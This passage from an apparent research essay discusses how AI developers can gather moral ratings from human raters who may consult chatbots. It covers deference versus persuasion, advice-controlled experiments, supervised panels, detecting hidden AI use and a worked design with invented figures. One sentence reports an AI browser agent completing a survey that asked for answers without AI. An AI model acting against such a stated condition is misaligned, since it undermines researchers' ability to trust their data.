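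This sign partly measures how well people argue. A competitive debater can answer objections to a view she doesn't hold, while a thoughtful rater may struggle to put a good answer into words. A rater can also ask a chatbot for an answer unless the developer prevents it.

She may have heard the answer already. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation with an AI system was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. This may be because a chatbot can respond to each user's doubts in conversation. If so, a rater who has argued with a chatbot will know its replies to the obvious objections and could repeat them without assessing them. An objection that didn't come up in the conversation would be a better test.

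Written explanations are easier to collect because the developer only has to add a text box to the rating task. If 300 raters explain their ratings in nearly the same words as a chatbot's reply, they probably copied it. If they describe the same consideration in their own words, relate it to other facts about the uncle, or say how much weight they gave it, they are more likely to have thought about it.

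Similarity between explanations is a poor measure of lost independence on its own. If a chatbot mentions a good reason that most people had missed, that reason will appear in many explanations, even if every rater assessed it carefully. Raters who reached their own view may also use a language model to write it up, which makes their wording similar without affecting their ratings.

Varied explanations can also mislead, by making raters look independent when they aren't. Suppose a chatbot tells 1,000 raters to keep the promise and gives no reason. Most of them follow it, then look for a justification to put in the text box. Some write about family, others about honesty and others about how hard moving is at the uncle's age. Their explanations would look like those of people who had judged independently and happened to agree. Krügel and colleagues suspected that participants in their trolley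 experiment also followed the advice first and justified it to themselves afterward.

It helps to compare these explanations with those of raters who received no advice. If 60% of advised raters but only 5% of unadvised raters mention that the uncle may have turned down other help, the advice has clearly made people aware of that consideration. But the comparison doesn't show that the consideration changed their ratings.

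### Combining the signs

The table lists what each sign should look like when reasons persuaded the raters and when they deferred.

| Sign | Reasoned persuasion | Deference | How the sign can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite advice to matched groups | The better case causes the larger shift | Similar shifts in both directions | Two good cases cause equal shifts; prior leanings and the ends of the scale cause unequal ones |
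| Persistence in private | The new view lasts | The view lasts if the rater trusts the adviser, and fades if she only went along | False claims and one-sided arguments can have lasting effects |
| New cases with the same feature | Judgments change only where the feature is present | No change, or a change whether or not the feature is present | The rater may have taken a principle on trust, or may see another relevant difference |
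| Refuting the reason | The rater moves back | The rater stays where she is | The mistake may discredit the adviser, or the rater may have found other reasons |
| Answering an objection | She answers it or reconsiders | She repeats the recommendation | Skilled arguers can defend almost anything |
| Written explanations | The reason in the rater's own words | Copied text, or a justification she found afterwards | Good reasons and AI writing tools both make explanations similar |

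Several signs can support a stronger conclusion than one, but only if they don't all go wrong for the same reason. Suppose a developer thinks it equally likely that most of the pool weighed the reasons and that most of it deferred. It then finds three signs of persuasion, each twice as likely if most raters weighed the reasons as if most deferred. If the signs go wrong independently, the odds become 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 to 1, a probability of about 89%. If they always go wrong together, the three provide no more evidence than one, and the probability is about 67%.

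Transfer, answers to objections and written explanations could easily all mislead for the same reason. Articulate raters will notice parallels between cases, defend themselves well and write distinctive explanations, whatever changed their minds. Opposite advice and refuted reasons have more varied weaknesses. The first can fail when ratings are already near the end of the scale, and the second when a mistake discredits the chatbot. A developer would therefore learn more from combining transfer with these two signs than from combining it with answers to objections and written explanations.

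The ratio of 2 to 1 is only an illustration. Researchers could roughly estimate the real ratios from the four-group experiment by comparing how often each sign appeared among raters who read only the reason and raters who read only the recommendation.

A pool may also contain both kinds of rater. Suppose advice moves the average rating of 1,000 raters from 60 to 48, and refuting the reason brings it back to 54. Half the raters may have returned to 60 while the other half stayed at 48, or everyone may have moved back halfway. In the first case, half the raters responded entirely to the reason, while in the second, every rater partly deferred. The developer could use the individual ratings to tell these cases apart if people answered consistently. But people often give slightly different answers to the same question, so the developer would probably need to test each rater on several cases.

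With enough such tests, a developer could reasonably conclude that, on the kind of question tested, a pool of raters had mostly followed a chatbot or had been persuaded in large part by reasons. The developer would have much more trouble identifying which individual raters had deferred. For ratings already collected in an ordinary round, it can examine only the written explanations, if it asked for any.

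## Ways to collect moral ratings when raters consult AI

A developer has more options if it plans before a round of ratings begins. It can record raters' views before they see any AI advice, control which advice they see, and keep some raters from using AI during the task. These measures serve different purposes, and all of them cost more than asking each rater once.

### A private rating before advice and another after

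A rater reads about the promise and gives a private rating, then reads a chatbot's advice and rates the case again. Psychologists call this arrangement a judge-advisor system, and *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) is one of many recent studies that use it to measure how far people rely on AI. If the rater starts at 60, reads advice that amounts to 20 and ends at 48, the weight she gave the advice is

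w = (first rating − second rating) / (first rating − advice) = 12/40 = 0.3

With only the second rating, the developer couldn't tell her from someone who had thought 48 all along. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports an average weight of 0.51 for experts' estimates in a pathology task. The experts moved their estimates towards the AI system's suggestions whether this made the estimates better or worse, and they did so more strongly under time pressure, which many raters also face.

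The first ratings help with representativeness, because advice given during the task can't have influenced them. Publishing both sets helps with legitimacy, since the uncle can see how much the chatbot changed the result. Timing alone doesn't make either set more accurate. Raters have to answer twice, and giving a first answer may change how they respond to the advice. In *First Impressions* (2026), AI summaries of customer reviews influenced people most when the summaries came first. People who had already read the reviews often didn't revise their opinions. A developer therefore shouldn't use the w it measures this way to correct ratings from people who may have asked a chatbot before forming a view.

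### Advice for, advice against, or none

Our rater might have moved from 60 towards 48 just because she thought about the case again. To find out, the developer can randomly assign raters, as in the comparisons described earlier, to receive advice for breaking the promise, advice against it, or no advice before the second rating.

Giving half the raters advice in one direction and half in the other measures the influence of advice and can partly cancel it. In the weighted model with w = 0.3, advice to answer 20 moves the average from the raters' own 55 to 44.5. If half the raters read advice to answer 20 and half read advice to answer 80, the average is 53.5. This protects representativeness, but it protects accuracy only if the chatbot's usual advice would have been wrong, and makes the ratings less accurate if that advice would have been right. The developer must also give some raters advice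 it thinks is bad, and should tell them so afterwards.

The number of raters a developer needs depends heavily on how much the AI's advice changes the ratings. In both trolley experiments by Krügel and colleagues, opposite advice from ChatGPT, with arguments, produced a gap of about 40 percentage points between groups on the bridge dilemma. A developer would need about 20 raters per group for an 80% chance of detecting a gap that large, and more than 1,500 per group for a gap of 5 points.

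### A comparison panel without AI

Raters may consult a chatbot before giving a first rating that is meant to be unadvised. To check for this, the developer can have a randomly chosen group rate under supervision, without access to AI, and compare their ratings with everyone else's. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* lists supervised settings among those at lower risk. Xu and Malkin suggest that survey platforms offer the locked-down browsers some students use for exams, and they treat screen recording as a last resort because it invades privacy.

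Supervising a panel prevents advice during the task from making its answers less representative. It also gives the developer evidence to show the uncle, if a comparable group without a chatbot gave similar answers. But supervision is expensive, some raters will refuse it, and people may give more respectable answers when watched.

Earlier conversations with chatbots can also influence the panel, and supervision can't undo that. In the exposure-bias example, 52% of a perfectly supervised panel would still say yes, compared with the 60% expected without AI exposure. If the panel and the other raters give similar answers, advice during the task may have little influence, or earlier advice may already have moved both groups as far as it could.

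Recruiting people who never use AI wouldn't solve this because, as discussed earlier, they may be unusually strict about promises. Some people do seem to avoid AI for moral reasons. Stanford's business school reports that survey participants who never used AI to help with their answers tended to worry about authenticity, and many thought using it would be cheating. However, these concerns were about using AI for surveys rather than for moral advice.

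Suppose half of the people who never use AI avoid it on principle, and only 44% of that half would say yes to breaking the promise. In the other half, 60% would say yes, the same as in the population without AI exposure. A pool of people who never use AI would then say yes 52% of the time, as the exposed pool did, but for a different reason. It would also do badly on legitimacy, because it would exclude everyone who uses the developer's product.

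### Detecting and deterring hidden AI use

When raters work unsupervised, a developer has to rely on asking them not to use AI, making it technically harder to use, and detecting its use. Xu and Malkin tested such a request on Prolific. It may have helped, since suspected AI use was 8% without the request and zero with it, but with so few people the difference was not statistically significant. Velutharambath and colleagues suggest that such warnings may give participants the idea of using AI.

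Technical obstacles to AI use can also make the data worse. When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting on MTurk, suspected AI use fell from 84% to 27.5% or more. However, 29% of responses were now useless, such as "yes" in reply to an open-ended question, and 14% lacked keystroke data, perhaps because participants had tampered with the page.

Xu and Malkin flagged suspected AI use mainly by checking whether a participant had copied the survey's text and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, or had pasted something for every open-ended question. Completion time did not help, because suspected AI users if anything took longer than others. When asked directly, all 150 Prolific participants denied using AI. Asking whom they would like to have dinner with worked surprisingly well, since 16 of the 46 suspected AI users named a scientist or technologist and only one other participant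 did. But raters would soon learn to answer such a question themselves.

*Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* estimates from simulations that undetected chatbot use, at the 9% rate it found, could shrink measured effects by 10% and raise the number of participants a study needs by up to 30%.

Fully automated respondents are easier to detect or deter, at least for now. According to a Prolific researcher quoted by Retraction Watch, the company's checker flagged all 125 surveys completed by AI systems and none of the 124 completed by people. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin gave a survey that asked for answers without AI to three AI agents that can operate a web browser. Claude and Gemini each refused in all 30 attempts, while Perplexity completed the survey in 7 of 30.

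These methods would still miss raters who read advice without pasting anything. Sehgal and colleagues recommend checking workers across many studies as well as individual answers. Excluding the 5% of workers with the most assisted submissions would have reduced the share of assisted submissions from 1% to 0.4%. A developer that employs the same raters for months has long enough records to do this. It could also offer a chatbot within the task, after the first rating, and log the conversation. Raters would then have less reason to consult one secretly, although none of these studies tested whether they would stop.

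### Records of AI exposure

A developer can ask raters how often they have asked a chatbot what someone ought to do, which chatbot they used, and on what questions. If comparable figures exist for the population, the developer could weight the ratings by chatbot use to make them more representative. Publishing a summary of the answers would also meet part of the demand for disclosure. The answers don't make any rating more accurate, but the developer can use them to check whether heavy users agree with a particular chatbot unusually often.

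Raters may forget such conversations or prefer not to mention them. Sehgal and colleagues tested for concealment with a list experiment. Some people saw a list of harmless statements, and others saw the same list plus "I have used ChatGPT or another AI tool to help complete a Prolific study." Everyone reported only how many statements were true of them, so nobody had to admit to using AI. The difference between the two groups' average counts estimates the share who had used it. This method gave 14%, compared with 11% when the researchers asked directly, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Concealment therefore may not be the main problem, but a list experiment can't detect use that people have forgotten.

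The chat histories that Sehgal and colleagues used don't depend on memory, and many people are willing to share such records. Of 767 weekly ChatGPT users who had donated their histories for an earlier study, 425 later shared their Prolific records too. A developer could ask a sample of its raters for their histories and use them to estimate how inaccurate the other raters' answers about their AI use are. This would intrude heavily on raters' privacy, because moral conversations are often about marriages, money or illness. To reduce the intrusion, a program on the rater's own computer could count the relevant conversations and send only the total.

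### Advisers that disagree with one another

If raters are going to read AI advice, the developer can give them different chatbots. Suppose different chatbots' recommendations have a standard deviation of 20 points, and raters give advice a weight of 0.3. If everyone uses the same chatbot, the choice of chatbot typically moves the average rating by 0.3 × 20 = 6 points. If the developer assigns each rater one of four chatbots with uncorrelated leanings, this falls to 6/√4 = 3 points. If their leanings have a correlation of 0.391, the figure Kohli found for models' errors on other tasks, it falls only to about 4.4 points.

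Two studies of open-ended answers also suggest that switching models adds limited variety. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared more than 70 models and found that different models often gave very similar answers. In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026), the average similarity was 0.857 between answers from the same model and 0.750 between answers from different models. Most pairs of models scored above the average for people, which was about 0.66. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) attributes the similarity between models to overlapping training data and similar training methods.

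*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) disputes part of this. Among pairs of answers to the same prompt that contained different ideas, 20% to 32% still scored above the 2025 paper's threshold for convergence. The pairs in the 2025 paper exceeded it two to three times as often, so some of the similarity may be real, but the critique doesn't settle whether it is. Similar text is also a poor measure of similar advice, because two chatbots can reach opposite verdicts in the same style. A developer should therefore choose advisers by asking them moral questions and comparing their recommendations, rather than by picking different companies.

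The critique also found that prompting reliably made models' answers more diverse. Instructing one chatbot to argue each side might therefore provide more useful variety than consulting four chatbots that lean the same way. Using several chatbots helps accuracy if their mistakes differ, and helps legitimacy if no single company controls them. But fewer raters then use each chatbot, so the developer learns less about each one's influence.

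### Small groups that never meet

Raters can also get reasons from one another. The developer can divide 1,000 raters into 200 groups of five that discuss the case separately, so that one persuasive person can't influence the whole pool.

Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017), in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, tested this arrangement on factual questions before the experiment on moral scenarios described earlier. A live audience of 5,180 people in Buenos Aires estimated eight quantities, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. Groups of five then had one minute per question to agree on answers to four of the questions, after which everyone gave individual estimates again. Among the 280 groups (1,400 people) with complete data, the average of four groups' answers had 49% less error than the average of all 1,400 first estimates.

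Answering a second time didn't explain this by itself, since the crowd's average improved by less than 3% on questions the groups hadn't discussed. In a follow-up with 100 students, participants said sharing arguments had contributed more to their agreement than averaging or deferring to confident members. Discussion made estimates within a group more alike but moved the groups' estimates further apart. Taking each revised estimate from a different group reduced the error by a further 26% on average, compared with taking several from the same group.

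These questions had correct answers, and Navajas and colleagues limit their conclusion to general knowledge. On a moral question, nobody could check whether four groups had done better than 1,400 individuals. But on any question, keeping groups apart limits how far one person's mistake or one misleading argument can spread.

We can calculate the cost in statistical independence with the formula for the effective number of raters. If each group agrees completely and the groups are unrelated, a rater has a correlation of 1 with 4 of the other 999 raters and 0 with the rest. The average correlation is 4/999, so the effective number is

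1,000 / [1 + 999 × (4/999)] = 1,000/5 = 200

The 1,000 raters count as 200 because each group in effect gives one answer, but the result can be just as precise. If every group settles on the average of its members' first ratings, the overall average doesn't change. The 200 group answers are less spread out than individual ratings, which makes up for their smaller number. If each group instead adopts the view of its most confident member, the other 800 raters' views don't affect the result.

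A shared chatbot would undo most of the benefit of separating raters into groups. If it created a correlation of 0.05 between raters in different groups, the effective number of raters would fall from 200 to about 18.

Separate groups are most valuable for legitimacy, because raters hear and answer one another's reasons without a single source dominating the pool. Group discussions are slow and hard to schedule. As the earlier experiments showed, people in a group may also compromise on a rating they don't hold in private, so the developer should collect private ratings before and after the discussion.

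### A complete design for the promise case

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to train on raters' opinions from before or after they read advice. It randomly selects 6,500 people from its rater pool, and 500 of them give one rating under supervision. The developer asks the other 6,000 to give a private first rating online without using AI. Their ratings average 55.

The developer then randomly divides the 6,000 raters into six groups of 1,000. One group only rereads the case, and the others read the material in the table. Half of the raters who read both arguments see the one for keeping the promise first. Everyone rates the case again in private, then answers questions about their past use of AI for moral advice. Before the experiment, separate readers check that the arguments for and against breaking the promise are accurate and about equally well written.

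The table shows three invented results. Each number is a group's average change in rating, minus the change in the group that only reread the case.

| What the group read | Reasons matter most | Recommendations matter most | Both matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Keep the promise", with reasons | −9 | −8 | −9 |
| "Break the promise", with reasons | +2 | +8 | +5 |
| "Keep the promise", no reasons | −1 | −7 | −4 |
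| "Break the promise", no reasons | +1 | +7 | +4 |
| Reasons on both sides, no recommendation | −7 | 0 | −4 |

If ratings vary as much as they did in the laptop experiment, each estimate has a margin of error of about 1.9 points. If a bare recommendation appears to move raters by 1 point, its true effect could therefore be zero, but is unlikely to be 3 points or more. The developer should decide before seeing the data how small an effect must be to count as negligible.

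The developer should also check the online first ratings for hidden AI use by comparing their average with the supervised panel's. If the panel's average is also near 55, hidden AI use probably hasn't affected the first ratings much. If it is several points away, the developer shouldn't assume the online raters gave their first ratings without AI advice.

A developer that wants the public's current views should train on the ratings from before the advice, whichever result it gets, because the advice would add an influence that the public hasn't had. A developer that wants views after reflection should also use these ratings if recommendations affect raters more than reasons do. In that case, raters move nearly as far without reasons as with them, and their average stays at 55 when they read the reasons on both sides, so their later ratings mainly reflect which recommendation the developer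 showed them.

Training on the ratings from after the advice is justified if the developer wants views after reflection and reasons matter most. The developer should use the ratings from the group that read both cases, since no recommendation influenced them. The order of the two cases should make little difference to these ratings, and some of the signs described earlier, such as sensible judgments about new cases, should support the same conclusion. The choice matters a great deal here because about 600 of every 1,000 raters were above the midpoint before the advice, but only about 460 are above it at the new average of 48. The Bradley-Terry score difference changes from 0.41 in favour of breaking the promise to 0.16 in favour of keeping it.

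If people's initial judgments and their judgments after reading the reasons both matter, the developer should keep the two sets of ratings apart. The raters who read both cases now average 51, and about 520 of 1,000 favour breaking the promise. Combining their ratings with an equal number from before would give 560 per 1,000, which represents neither set. The developer could train a separate reward model on each. Both models would favour breaking the promise, but by 0.41 on the first ratings and only 0.08 on the later ones. That drop is a reason for the chatbot to explain both sides to the user before it recommends anything.

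Xu and Malkin paid $1.25 for a five-minute survey. At that rate, the 6,000 online raters would cost $7,500, not counting platform fees or the more expensive supervised panel. Repeating this for 40 common kinds of moral question would cost $300,000. A developer could afford that for questions its users often ask, but not for every answer it wants rated. For other questions, it would have to assume that raters respond to advice much as they did on the most similar question it had tested.
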